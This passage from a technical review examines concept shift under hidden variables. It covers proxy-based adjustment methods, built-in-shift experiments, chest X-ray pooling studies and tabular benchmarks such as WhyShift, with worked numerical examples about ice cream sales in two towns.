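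These methods need to know which training examples belong together. On FEMNIST, mixing the writers brought accuracy most of the way back to ERM's. This grouping is a weak kind of environment label, since the developer never has to name or describe the environment, whereas Kirk and Krueger's claim was about ERM without labels.

### Proxies recorded for each example

When the inputs don't reveal enough about Z, a developer can measure a proxy variable W that carries information about it. For example, a family's income can serve as a proxy for its socioeconomic status. If W is available wherever the model runs, the developer can add it to the inputs. A proxy can also help when only the training data contain it, because the developer can use it to learn how Z relates to the other variables and then adjust for a new environment.

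*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) assumes that P(X given Z) and P(Y given X, Z) are the same everywhere and only P(Z) changes. To adjust from environment a to environment b, it multiplies the weight of each value z by P(z given E = b) / P(z given E = a) and rescales the weights to sum to one.

In town A, a person in shorts is in the sun with probability 0.941. Sun is one eighth as common in B as in A, and sunless conditions are 4.5 times as common. Multiplying by these ratios gives weights of 0.941 × 0.125 = 0.118 for sun and 0.059 × 4.5 = 0.265 for no sun. After rescaling, the weight on sun is 0.308, and the prediction is 0.9 × 0.308 + 0.1 × 0.692 = 0.346, which is correct for B. We can infer how common sun is in B from its shorts rate, so this correction requires no purchase data from B.

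This calculation uses the purchase rates in and out of the sun, which the developer can't observe directly if nobody recorded the weather. A proxy can supply them. Suppose that in town A the records also say whether each person wears sunglasses, which 70% of people do in the sun and 10% do otherwise. The developer sees only these shares:

| | Share of all people | Share who are in this group and buy ice cream |
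|---|---|---|
| Shorts and sunglasses | 0.452 | 0.4036 |
| Shorts only | 0.228 | 0.1764 |
| Sunglasses only | 0.128 | 0.1024 |
| Neither | 0.192 | 0.0576 |

The first column of numbers forms a two-by-two matrix M, with a row for each value of X and a column for each value of W. The second column forms a matrix N in the same way. Shorts, sunglasses and purchases are independent given the weather, so each matrix is a sum of two terms, one for each kind of weather. Each term in N is the matching term in M multiplied by the purchase rate in that weather. The eigenvalues of M⁻¹N are therefore the two purchase rates. Here they add up to 1 and multiply to 0.09, so they are 0.9 and 0.1.

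The eigenvectors give the share of people in sunglasses in each kind of weather, and the remaining quantities can be calculated from those shares. The data don't show which of the two values is sun, but the prediction is the same whichever one we label sun.

In this example, shorts have no effect on purchases. When X does affect Y, *Adapting to Shifts in Latent Confounders via Observed Concepts and Proxies*, by Kusner, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, also requires a concept variable C. This is a recorded summary, such as a doctor's notes on an infection, and for each value of Z, X affects Y only through C. The developer then does the eigenvalue calculation at a fixed value of C. The paper's proof covers discrete data, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues extend it to continuous measurements, with Z still discrete. X and W must each have at least as many values as Z, and every value of Z that occurs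 in the new environment must also occur in training.

These results show that "never" was too strong in the reply to the objection. Records from one town, with no environment labels and no interventions, can be enough to recover how a hidden variable works. But the calculation relies on assumptions about the causal structure, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that these usually can't be tested because Z is hidden. If sunglasses wearers liked ice cream for some reason other than the weather, the calculation would give the wrong purchase rates.

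A simulation by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues shows how much the structure matters. They designed it to make ERM fail, with one value of Z making up 10% of the training environment and 90% of the target. The table gives the chance that each model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Method | Training environment | Target |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.956 | 0.686 |
| Network that infers Z, without the assumed structure | 0.955 | 0.673 |
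| Network that infers Z, with the assumed structure | 0.943 | 0.813 |
| Adjustment using the true Z in training | 0.784 | 0.917 |
| ERM trained on the target | 0.761 | 0.919 |

The second row is directly relevant to the objection. Its network had a hidden layer for the unrecorded variable and received the same proxy and concept data, but it did no better than ERM. The method improved on ERM because it used knowledge of which variables depend on which, though it closed only about half of the gap. The proxy in this experiment was noisy, and a more literal version of the eigenvalue method did worse than ERM at the same level of noise.

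### One proxy and a mixture of experts

Good concept variables are rare. Prashant and colleagues do not need one. They use either a single proxy with a finite number of values or data from several sources. With several sources, the source of each example replaces the proxy, and only one source needs recorded outcomes.

Their model is a mixture of experts. A gate estimates P(Z given X), and one expert for each value of Z estimates P(Y given X, Z). The model averages the experts' outputs, using the gate's probabilities as weights. This structure helps here because a change in P(Z) affects only the gate. In a new environment, the method estimates P(Z) from the unlabelled inputs and reweights the gate as in the calculation for town B, without changing the experts or needing the proxy.

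The gate learns by predicting the proxy through Z:

P(W given X) = sum over z of P(W given Z = z) × P(Z = z given X)

Many pairs of factors can give the same left-hand side, so the method needs further conditions. The proxy must be independent of X given Z, and its distributions for the different values of Z must be linearly independent. The same input can occur with several values of Z, but for every value z there must be some input at which P(Z = z | X) is at least η, where η is more than one half. The error in the estimated gate is then at most of the order of (1 − η)/(2η − 1), which is zero when η = 1.

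In the pooled data from the two towns, 77% of people in shorts are in the sun, and 83% of people not in shorts are out of the sun. So η is 0.77 and the expression is about 0.44, which is too large to be useful for a probability. Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 when inputs have many informative features. That is plausible, but when inputs usually reveal Z, there is also less concept shift to correct. The method helps most when some inputs make Z obvious and many others leave it uncertain.

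The guarantee also covers only the gate, not the experts. At an input where two values of Z are both likely, the outcomes determine only the weighted average of the two experts' predictions. The model has to learn the separate predictions from similar inputs where Z is clearer. The experts share every layer except the last, which encourages this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

In a synthetic test with three values of Z, one value made up 15% of the training data and 70% of the test data. ERM was right 48.4% of the time and the mixture of experts 89.6%. Group DRO scored 46.5% even though it received the true values of Z during training, as expected if no single rule works. The gains were smaller on American census data, where one group made up 5% of the training data and 95% of the test data. Accuracy at predicting employment, with disability as the hidden variable, rose from 67.0%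 to 70.9%. Accuracy at predicting long commutes, with state of residence hidden, rose from 55.2% to 65.8%, but the proxy in that test was artificial.

### Imperfect proxies

Most proxy methods rely on an assumption called completeness. For the proxy, it means that two different distributions of Z never produce the same distribution of W. If Z and W take finitely many values, the table of P(W given Z), with one column for each value of Z, must have linearly independent columns.

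Sunglasses satisfy this when the weather has two values. The table is

| | Sun | No sun |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| No sunglasses | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Its determinant is 0.6, which isn't zero, so the share of people in sunglasses determines the share of sun. If "no sun" is divided into cloud and rain, with 10% of people wearing sunglasses in either, the table gains a third column identical to the second, and completeness fails. A town with half sun and half cloud and a town with half sun and half rain both have 40% of people in sunglasses. But if people buy ice cream 90% of the time in sun, 50% in cloud and 10% in rain, the purchase rate is 70% in the first town and 50% in the second, so the proxy doesn't determine the purchase rate.

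Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) show in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* that a weaker condition can be enough. They group values of Z that the proxy can't distinguish into the same class, so here sun is one class and cloud or rain is the other. The class proportions must then differ enough across training environments that the matrix of class shares, with one row per environment, has rank equal to the number of classes. Diverse data help here too, but the developer must again know which environment each example came from.

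Suppose cloud and rain are always equally common, so that the purchase rate averages 30% when it isn't sunny. One training town is sunny 80% of the time and has a purchase rate of 78%. Another is sunny 10% of the time and has a rate of 36%. Solving the two equations gives a purchase rate of 90% when it is sunny and 30% when it isn't. If 40% of people in a new town wear sunglasses, it must be sunny there half the time, so the predicted purchase rate is 60%.

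This prediction is right only if cloud and rain are also equally common in the new town. If it never rains there, the true rate is 70%. Data from the two training towns can't reveal the error, because two equations with two unknowns always have a solution here. Rahiminasab and colleagues acknowledge that their approach fails when the differences that matter for Y lie within a single class. A weaker proxy makes that more likely, since it puts more values of Z into the same class.

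Their practical method chooses which examples to collect proxy measurements for, and also uses a few labelled target examples. In their first synthetic test, the hidden variable changes how Y depends on X but not the distribution of X, so unlabelled inputs would be useless as context. Under the largest shift, the method's mean squared error was 0.40, compared with 0.73 for ERM with a few target labels, 1.09 for an earlier proxy method, and 0.20 for a version with access to all the target data. Under the smallest shift, ERM with a few labels was slightly better, at 0.073 compared with 0.080. On census records with an artificial hidden variable, proxy and outcome, the errors under the largest shift were much closer, at 0.132 for the new method and 0.150 for the earlier one. The earlier method used no target labels and received proxy measurements for randomly chosen examples, so its disadvantage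 may come partly from these differences rather than from the assumption of completeness.

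## Experiments in which the shift is built in

When researchers design the shift in a dataset, they can tell why a model fails on it. In the simplest experiments, they write the equations that generate the data, hide one variable from the model and change that variable's distribution between environments. Other researchers alter real images or choose which real datasets to combine.

### A pooled trend with the wrong sign

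In Simpson's paradox, a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. Reddy and colleagues produce it with a hidden confounder Z whose mean differs between environments. In their simulation, Y rises with X in each environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data slopes downwards. IRM, REx and Group DRO do no better than the pooled regression.

The equations from a companion run show how this can happen:

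X = 0.3Z + W

Y = X − 2Z + U

W and U are noise, and Z averages −2 in one training environment and 2 in the other. If Z, W and U each have variance 1 within an environment, the best slope is 0.45 in both environments. This is below the true effect of X, which is 1, because high X tends to occur with high Z, and Z lowers Y. Between the environments, the effect of Z on Y outweighs that of X. X averages −0.6 in the first and 0.6 in the second, while Y averages 3.4 in the first and −3.4 in the second. A single line fitted to the pooled data has a slope of −1.07.

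A more flexible model would make much the same mistake. With unlimited data, its prediction would fall as X rises from −2.5 to 2.5, a range that contains about 96% of the training examples.

Reddy and colleagues then gave the regression summary statistics of X in each environment, such as its mean, standard deviation and quantiles, and the slope became positive. In the equations above, the mean of X is 0.3 times the mean of Z, so it shows how high each environment's line lies. Adding these statistics is a simple form of the context methods, and it requires a group of inputs from the new environment. It also works better here because the equations are linear, and two training environments are enough to determine a straight line but not a curve.

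### Adding proxies one by one

A summary of the environment gives the typical value of Z there, but not its value for a particular example. A proxy measured for each example can supply the value for that example. When Reddy and colleagues added a proxy to the first simulation, the error fell further than it had with the summary statistics.

The companion run used test environments where Z averages 0 and 4, with up to 20 proxies, each equal to 0.1Z plus noise. As the number of proxies rose, the mean squared error and the concept shift both fell. The same happened with a single proxy as it became less noisy, and with 20 hidden confounders that each had a proxy.

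The table shows what linear regression would learn from unlimited data if every noise term had variance 1. The errors are averages over the two test environments.

| Inputs | Coefficient of X | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| X | −1.07 | 22.4 |
| X and 20 proxies | −0.22 | 11.8 |
| X and the environment's mean of X | 0.45 | 4.7 |
| X, the environment's mean of X and 20 proxies | 0.53 | 4.1 |
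| X and Z itself | 1 | 1.0 |

Twenty weak proxies halve the error but leave the coefficient of X negative. A single proxy does better than the environment's mean only if the standard deviation of its noise is below about 0.1. A developer therefore can't judge a proxy just by whether it relates to Z, because how much it helps also depends on its noise.

Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison with non-linear equations, using neural networks and boosted decision trees. When the test environments had values of Z far from those in training, models given only X did poorly. Models that also received summary statistics did better, and those that received proxies did better still.

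### When more training data makes predictions worse

A pooled model's error usually levels off as data accumulate, but it can rise if the concept shift is strong enough. In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn work out when the error rises for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

Suppose there are P independent inputs, each with variance 1. The coefficients are β in the training environment and β′ in the test environment, while the distribution of X stays the same. With no data, ridge regression predicts zero for everything, and its excess loss in the test environment is the squared length of β′. With unlimited data it learns β, and its excess loss is

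|β′ − β|² = |β′|² − 2β·β′ + |β|²

Unlimited data is therefore better than none only if

β·β′ / |β|² > 1/2

The left side measures how much of the learned rule still holds in the test environment. Nguyen and colleagues let the number of examples and the number of inputs grow together in a fixed ratio to find what happens between the two extremes. With the best penalty for the training environment, the excess loss moves steadily from its starting value to its final one. More data always helps if the left side is above one half and always hurts if it is below. Noise in the training outcomes affects how fast the loss changes, but not the direction.

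The threshold is simple in three special cases. If all the coefficients shrink by the same factor, more data hurts once they fall below half their old size. If the coefficient vector keeps its length but changes direction, more data hurts once it has turned by more than 60 degrees. If some inputs stop predicting the outcome and the rest are unaffected, more data hurts when the remaining inputs account for less than half of |β|².

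Nguyen and colleagues study one training environment, but the comparison between no data and unlimited data also works for a pool. Suppose two environments have the same distribution of X, and their coefficient vectors, β₁ and β₂, are equally long and at right angles. If the second environment supplies a share v of the data, the pooled rule has coefficients (1 − v)β₁ + vβ₂. In the second environment, this rule has a lower error than predicting zero only if v is above about 29%. With a smaller share, unlimited pooled data gives worse predictions there than no data, even though some of the pooled data came from that environment.

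The change may not be steady if some inputs vary much more than others. Ridge regression learns the effects of highly variable inputs first. If the shift affects those inputs, a moderate amount of data can be worse than either a little or a lot. If it affects the less variable inputs, more data helps at first and then hurts.

### The same threshold in a transformer

Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory on a small eight-layer transformer. They trained it on about a million linear functions of 32 inputs. For each question, the transformer received example pairs of X and Y and had to predict Y for one more X. They then tested it on 10,000 new functions, where the Y to be predicted was computed with different coefficients from those used in the examples.

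The errors closely matched the ridge formula. More examples improved the prediction when the shift was weak and worsened it when the shift was strong, so longer contexts do not always help. In the handwriting experiments, more characters from the same writer raised accuracy, but here the extra examples came from the wrong environment.

When the shift affected only the highly variable inputs, the error of a transformer trained on inputs with equal variances rose by a large amount before falling. A transformer trained on inputs with unequal variances adjusted for the difference and largely avoided this increase.

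In a third test, Nguyen and colleagues trained logistic regression on between 10,000 and 60,000 images of handwritten digits and clothing. They broke each test image into components and shuffled the less variable ones between images, so that those components no longer predicted the label. When they left few components unshuffled, the models trained on more images were less accurate.

These experiments cover a single abrupt change, and the exact theory applies only to linear models. Because the experiments are designed to make the old pattern fail, they show what a strong shift does but not how common such shifts are.

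### What Coloured MNIST models

Coloured MNIST, a set of red and green digits, is a standard test of methods for out-of-distribution generalisation. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one of the usual training environments and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

This does produce concept shift. For a green digit with a high shape, the probability of the label "high" is 96% in the first training environment, 92% in the second and 25% in the test environment. ERM averages the two training probabilities, as it does in the example of the two towns.

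Unlike the weather in the two towns, the colour is visible. A developer who suspects that it is misleading can convert the images to grey and keep a rule that is right 75% of the time everywhere. Coloured MNIST therefore tests whether a method ignores a misleading input when a stable one is available. Success on it is not evidence that the method can cope with a hidden cause that leaves no stable rule.

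### Can larger shifts help?

Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that larger differences between training environments bring ERM closer to an invariant predictor. One of their experiments changes the second training environment of Coloured MNIST so that colour matches the label 50% of the time instead of 80%. The table shows accuracy in the first training environment and in the unseen test environment.

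| Colour match in training | Method | First training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | ERM | 83.6% | 28.3% |
| 90% and 80% | IRM | 85.2% | 15.2% |
| 90% and 50% | ERM | 76.3% | 49.5% |
| 90% and 50% | IRM | 63.8% | 57.4% |
| Grey images | ERM | 64.6% | 64.5% |

The improvement is real, but it comes from the lower average colour match rather than the size of the shift. With equal amounts of data from each environment, the average match falls from 85% to 70%. Shape matches the label 75% of the time, so it becomes the better guide, and the pooled predictor's yes-or-no answers should follow it. Two environments with colour matches of 100% and 60% differ just as much as 90% and 50%, but their average is 80%, so the predictor's answers would follow colour. With two identical environments at 70%, the answers would follow shape even though there is no shift.

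Zheng and Teng's design can't separate these explanations. In a longer series of runs, they kept the match at 90% in the first environment and lowered it from 80% to 45% in the second, which widened the gap between the environments and reduced the average match at the same time.

The trained models also fell well short of the ideal. With matches of 90% and 50%, a model that predicted from shape alone would be 75% accurate in the test environment, but ERM reached only 49.5%. Even models trained on grey images reached only about 65%, possibly because they had fitted some of the reversed labels. When Zheng and Teng swapped the colours of the test images, ERM's accuracy in the first environment fell from 76.3% to 43.6%, so it still relied heavily on colour. Even the ideal pooled predictor would use colour in its probabilities, giving a green digit with a high shape an 88% chance of the label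 "high" when the correct chance in the test environment is 25%.

Their regression experiment has the same problem. As in the example by Arjovsky and colleagues, X1 is a cause of Y and X2 is Y plus noise. Zheng and Teng compared three environments, in which the variance of the noise in X2 ran from 1 to 3, with thirty in which it ran from 1 to 30. Each environment supplied 10,000 examples. Since the noise in Y has variance 1, pooled least squares gives X2 a coefficient of

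1 / (1 + average variance of the noise in X2)

ERM's weight on X2 is 0.33 with three environments and 0.06 with thirty, so the learned rule comes closer to the invariant one, which ignores X2. But a single environment with a noise variance of 15.5, the average of the thirty, would also give 0.06, because ERM relies less on X2 when X2 predicts Y poorly.

### The assumption that rules out hidden causes

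Zheng and Teng prove that the ERM solution is an invariant predictor if the inputs include all the direct causes of Y and their linear effect on Y is the same everywhere. They explicitly exclude confounders that could disturb this effect. The argument about hidden variables does not make this assumption.

The result also requires that the inputs contain no effects of Y that help predict it. The paper's own regression example has no hidden confounder, yet least squares gives some weight to X2, an effect of Y, at any finite level of noise.

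Zheng and Teng give two more theorems, which would guarantee accurate predictions in most environments when the shift is large. The theorems can't be right as stated. They assume only an upper limit on the KL divergence between environments, and the guarantee becomes stronger as that limit rises. Environments that hardly differ also satisfy a high limit, so the theorems would imply that any predictor is accurate there, even one that is always wrong.

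Without the assumption about causes, a larger shift can do the opposite of what they claim. If town A were always sunny and town B never were, the lowest average excess loss for a single rule would rise from 0.098 to 0.248 nats.

### More environments, with and without a way to tell them apart

Adding environments helps more clearly when a model learns how the correct rule changes between them. *Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025) tests this on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, varying the number of training environments from 5 to 100 while keeping the test environments fixed. Test error falls below 10% with 20 environments and stays below 5% with more than 50.

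The model in that experiment learns how the right parameters vary across environments, whereas plain ERM on pooled inputs fits a single rule to all of them. Each new environment gives the model another example of how the parameters vary, just as the extra climates did for the model that had a town's shorts rate as an input. The result therefore doesn't show that training on a hundred environments would make a single rule work.

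*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that methods ignoring information about the environment are suboptimal when the best classifier varies substantially between environments. It also points out that one classifier does well in every environment for many of the image tasks in this field. Success on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method will work when the best classifier varies.

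### When a second hospital lowers accuracy

In controlled experiments with real images, researchers can choose the sources but not the process that generated the data. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four public collections of chest X-rays, each with between 100,000 and 243,000 images. They trained the same type of neural network on data from one hospital or two, for nine yes-or-no labels such as pneumonia, and ran each configuration three times.

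The study tested each model on patients from both hospitals, split into four groups by hospital and by whether they had the condition. It compared models by their accuracy in the group where they did worst. Adding training data from the second hospital lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included patients from that hospital. When the total number of training images was kept constant, accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons.

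Compton and colleagues attribute this to differences in how common each condition is. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of images in one collection and 1.3% in another. A model can use signs of the hospital to predict the condition, and those signs are easy to find. A network given a square of 8 by 8 pixels could tell one pair of collections from the other pair with 99.6% accuracy. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whose condition would be guessed correctly from the hospital alone, and fell for the others.

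But this differs from the two towns because the input reveals the environment. Suppose a shadow on the X-ray is 20 times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. The chance of pneumonia given the shadow is then 59% in the first collection and 21% in the second. A model that can identify the hospital should give different probabilities. If it must answer yes or no, it will classify every patient with the shadow in the second collection as negative and miss those who have pneumonia. Average accuracy can therefore rise while accuracy in the worst group falls.

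The drops are therefore a serious warning for a hospital that needs to find rare cases, but they don't show that the pooled probabilities were wrong. A model that relies on signs of which hospital the data came from could still give wrong probabilities at a third hospital. Compton and colleagues also note that the collections may have used different labelling procedures, which would be another source of concept shift.

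The study tried to remove the link between hospital and condition by discarding healthy patients from the hospital where the condition was rarer. This improved the two-hospital model in 45 of the 47 bad cases, but the model trained on balanced data beat the single-hospital model in only 33 of them. Balancing also made the model worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, probably because it left fewer images to learn from. The study did not try giving some images more weight instead of discarding others, and the measure it used to decide when to stop training did not account for the hospital groups.

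*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) reports a similar decline for breast X-rays. A model trained only on the home dataset performed best on that dataset. Adding one outside dataset lowered performance, and adding two lowered it further. At a fixed decision threshold, the share of cancers and other positive cases that the model detected fell from about 66% to 53–55%, while accuracy on negative cases changed little. The threshold can't fully explain the decline, because the models also became worse at ranking positive cases above negative ones, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

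## What real datasets show

Experiments with a built-in concept shift cannot show how often such shifts occur in real data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, looked for them in tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet). Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses three sets of US census records and two of traffic records. The models predict, for example, whether a person earns more than $50,000 or whether a taxi ride takes more than half an hour. Most of the environments are US states, and the rest are cities or years.

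### Dividing a drop in accuracy

To find out how much of a drop in accuracy comes from changed inputs and how much from concept shift, Liu and colleagues use the method of Cai and colleagues, which compares environments over a shared distribution that favours inputs common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x in the old and new environments, the shared distribution is proportional to

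p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The method moves the model to the new environment in three steps. It changes the inputs from the old distribution to the shared one, swaps the old P(Y given X) for the new one, and changes the inputs from the shared distribution to the new one. The loss added in the middle step is the part due to concept shift. With real data the old and new input distributions are unknown, so the method trains a classifier to guess which environment an input came from and uses its probabilities to reweight the examples.

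In the two-town example, a model trained in town A has a log loss of 0.506 there and 0.853 in town B, a rise of 0.347. The middle step raises the loss by 0.407. The two changes of inputs together lower it by 0.060, because the model's worst predictions in B are for people in shorts, who are less common there.

The middle step can overstate how wrong the model's rule is. If the chance of the outcome at some input falls from 90% to 60%, a model that answers "yes" loses 30 points of accuracy at that input, and the method attributes all of it to concept shift. But "yes" is still the best answer, so retraining on local data would not recover any of the loss.

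### How often concept shift dominates

Liu and colleagues report that concept shift caused more than half of the drop in accuracy in 87.2% of 169 pairs of environments, and more than 60% of it in 70.2% of them. It is unclear which pairs were counted. The paper describes the 169 in one place as all the pairs in its main settings and in another as those where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, and its introduction gives the share as 80%. On any of these readings, concept shift caused most of the drop in most pairs.

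The table shows the seven pairs studied most closely. The last column gives the R² of a straight line that predicts accuracy in the new environment from accuracy in the old one, across 22 algorithms with 200 configurations each. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Task | Old and new environment | Drop in points | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride time | New York City, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
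| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severity of road accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York in 2010 and 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly younger, mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

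Liu and colleagues found so few natural examples dominated by a change in the inputs that they constructed the last pair by sampling different age groups within California. In the last two rows, performance in the old environment was a good guide to choosing a model for the new one, but it was a much poorer guide in the other five.

Concept shift is stronger across some kinds of boundary than others. For five widely used benchmarks, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest demographic group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. They then compared its error rate with that of the best model for the smaller group. The two error rates were close, so a similar rule worked for both groups. Unlike the three-step method, this comparison does not count an outcome that is merely harder to predict as concept shift.

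Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables explain the shifts between states, since a person's income also depends on economic and political conditions that the census form doesn't record. Some of these conditions, such as state policy, are the same for everyone in a state. Recording the policy would give a model little more information than the state's name, unless several states shared that policy.

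### Finding a missing variable

Researchers searched for the variable missing from an income model that was trained on 20,000 people in California and was 10.3 percentage points less accurate in Puerto Rico. Using labelled records from both places, they fitted a model for each over the shared distribution of inputs, then trained a small decision tree to predict where the two models disagreed. The tree identified college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

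Those jobs depend on communication, so the researchers guessed that language mattered. The census survey records how well people speak English, but the standard income dataset leaves this out. When the researchers added it, the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

In California, the new column raised accuracy only from 81.4% to 81.5%, so a developer who chose columns by how much they helped there would probably have left it out. People with limited English are presumably too small a minority in California for the column to affect average accuracy much, but what the model learns about them applies to a large part of Puerto Rico's population.

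A person's English may only be a proxy for the missing cause, since Puerto Rico and California also differ in their job markets and cost of living. Adding the English column did not significantly improve the models when the researchers moved them from California to South Dakota instead. The researchers also needed recorded incomes from Puerto Rico to identify the column, so they could not have run the same search for a place that had supplied no data.

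A developer who can collect a few new labels can also use the tree to decide where to collect them. Adding 250 records from the group the tree identified improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 random records from the island. Liu and colleagues present all this as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis.

Changing the algorithm was less reliable. Ensembles of decision trees had competitive accuracy in six of the seven new environments, but they lost about as much accuracy as other models when moved from the old environment to the new one, so their advantage may come from a better fit to the old environment. The ranking of the algorithms changed between pairs of environments. Methods that optimise for a worst case did well in some settings and badly in others, and improved when the researchers tuned them on a small labelled sample from the new environment.

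### Why image benchmarks rarely test this

In most image datasets, people label each picture by looking at it. The picture therefore contains nearly everything that determines the label, and P(Y given X) is much the same wherever the picture came from. For this reason, Liu and colleagues consider strong concept shift unlikely in such data unless the labels are very noisy. Moving from photographs to sketches, for example, is a covariate shift, and it is difficult because the two kinds of picture hardly overlap.

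Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, recount a well-known 2020 comparison in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested many methods on image datasets, including IRM and REx, and found that none systematically beat ERM. Their test suite, DomainBed, became a standard, but its scores are now mainly of historical interest because they come from much older networks. The comparison also consisted largely of tasks where one rule can be right everywhere, so it couldn't show how ERM performs when no such rule exists.

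*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) separates two kinds of shift in image data: "diversity shift", where the new environment has features that are absent from the training data, and "correlation shift", where a feature present in both has a different association with the label. The standard benchmarks PACS and OfficeHome mainly show diversity shift, and Coloured MNIST mainly shows correlation shift. Methods that did better on one kind of shift tended to have no advantage on the other. But even Coloured MNIST has an input whose relationship to the label is stable, so neither group of benchmarks is a good test of shift caused by a hidden variable.

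The argument about image labels fails when the label comes from something other than the image. If a hospital labels a scan with a diagnosis made later from a blood test, the scan may not show everything that determined the diagnosis. Hidden variables can then cause concept shift in medical images, as they can in census records.

### Models with all the columns beat models with only the causes

If causal relationships are stable, a model that uses only the causes of Y should generalize better to new settings than one that uses every available column. Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 tabular tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

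The researchers sorted each dataset's columns using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They classed a column as causal only if it almost certainly influenced the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome influenced it. A wider set, "arguably causal", added columns whose influence was plausible but uncertain, or might run in both directions. For diabetes, the causal columns included education and former smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure was in neither set, because it is more plausibly an effect of diabetes.

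For each set of columns, the researchers trained a range of models, tuned them on data from the training environments, and tested them in both those environments and new ones. In all 16 tasks, the best models using all the columns were more accurate than the best models using only causal columns, both inside and outside the training environments. Within the margin of error, they also lost no more accuracy in the new environments than the causal models did. The arguably causal set had the second-highest accuracy. Adding likely effects of the outcome to the causal columns improved accuracy in new environments too.

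Nastl and Hardt also tested methods designed to find stable relationships automatically. In the eight tasks with enough training environments, IRM and REx typically performed about as well as standard models restricted to the causal or arguably causal columns. Algorithms for discovering causes from the data either failed to run or selected columns that worked no better than those the researchers had picked.

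This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that the causal rule has the best worst case over arbitrarily large interventions on the inputs, provided the inputs include every cause of Y. Few real datasets meet that condition. The strictest selection also discards much of the information. For predicting how long patients stay in intensive care, it kept 5 of 7,491 columns. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, the causal columns gave the best accuracy in a new environment only when the shift was strong.

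### Hidden confounding as an explanation

Reddy and colleagues attribute these results to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. If so, even the true causes of Y have no stable relation to it, and methods such as IRM search for a stable relation that doesn't exist. The extra columns help because some of them are proxies for the confounders.

The table gives accuracies from their 2025 preprint, averaged over several of the same tasks. XGBoost builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier trees. VREx is the version of REx that penalizes the variance of the losses.

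| Method | Training environments, all columns | New environments, causal columns | New environments, arguably causal columns | New environments, all columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2% | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 83.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 78.4% | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 71.2% | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 59.7% | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

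Most of the improvement comes from adding the arguably causal columns. Adding the remaining columns slightly reduces accuracy in new environments for three of the five methods.

The gap between ERM and the other methods partly reflects poor training. These figures are averages over five random configurations, and VREx is right less than 60% of the time even in its training environments. After tuning on five tasks, the neural network scored 80.9% in new environments, Group DRO 79.6% and IRM 65.5%. On three of those tasks, IRM had exactly the same accuracy with every random seed, as would happen if it always gave the more common answer. On diabetes, its accuracy in new environments averaged 43%, with a standard deviation of 32 points. Leaving diabetes out narrows the gap between IRM and the neural network from about 15 points to 9. These scores are therefore weak evidence that looking for a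 stable rule itself lowers accuracy.

*Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same lead author, offers a possible explanation for XGBoost's lead. It argues that boosting implicitly finds stable environments within pooled data and predicts well inside each. The accent in the ice cream example worked in a similar way. But in the table, XGBoost loses 8.2 points between the training environments and the new ones, while Group DRO loses 6.1, so at least part of XGBoost's lead comes from a better fit everywhere.

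### Two inequalities that cannot both be strict

Reddy and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why learning environment-specific rules is better than enforcing a single stable one. They measure a model's success by I(Y; f(X)), the information its predictions give about the outcome. This is an imperfect measure, because a model that always gives the wrong yes-or-no answer also has the highest possible score, as they acknowledge. Besides label shift and concept shift, their account uses these quantities:

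- conditional informativeness, I(X; Y given E), is what the inputs reveal about the outcome within an environment
- feature shift, I(X; E), is what the inputs reveal about the environment
- variation, I(X; E given Y), is what the inputs reveal about the environment once the outcome is known
- the residual, I(X; Y given f(X)), is the information about the outcome that the inputs contain and the predictions miss

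Their general formula is correct:

I(Y; f(X)) = conditional informativeness − residual + ½ (label shift − concept shift) + ½ (feature shift − variation)

They then claim that the last two brackets cancel when a hidden confounder affects both X and Y. They argue that if X causes Y, variation is at least as large as feature shift, and label shift is at least as large as concept shift. If Y causes X, both inequalities reverse. In either case, only the first two terms would remain, so improving a model would mean raising its conditional informativeness and lowering its residual.

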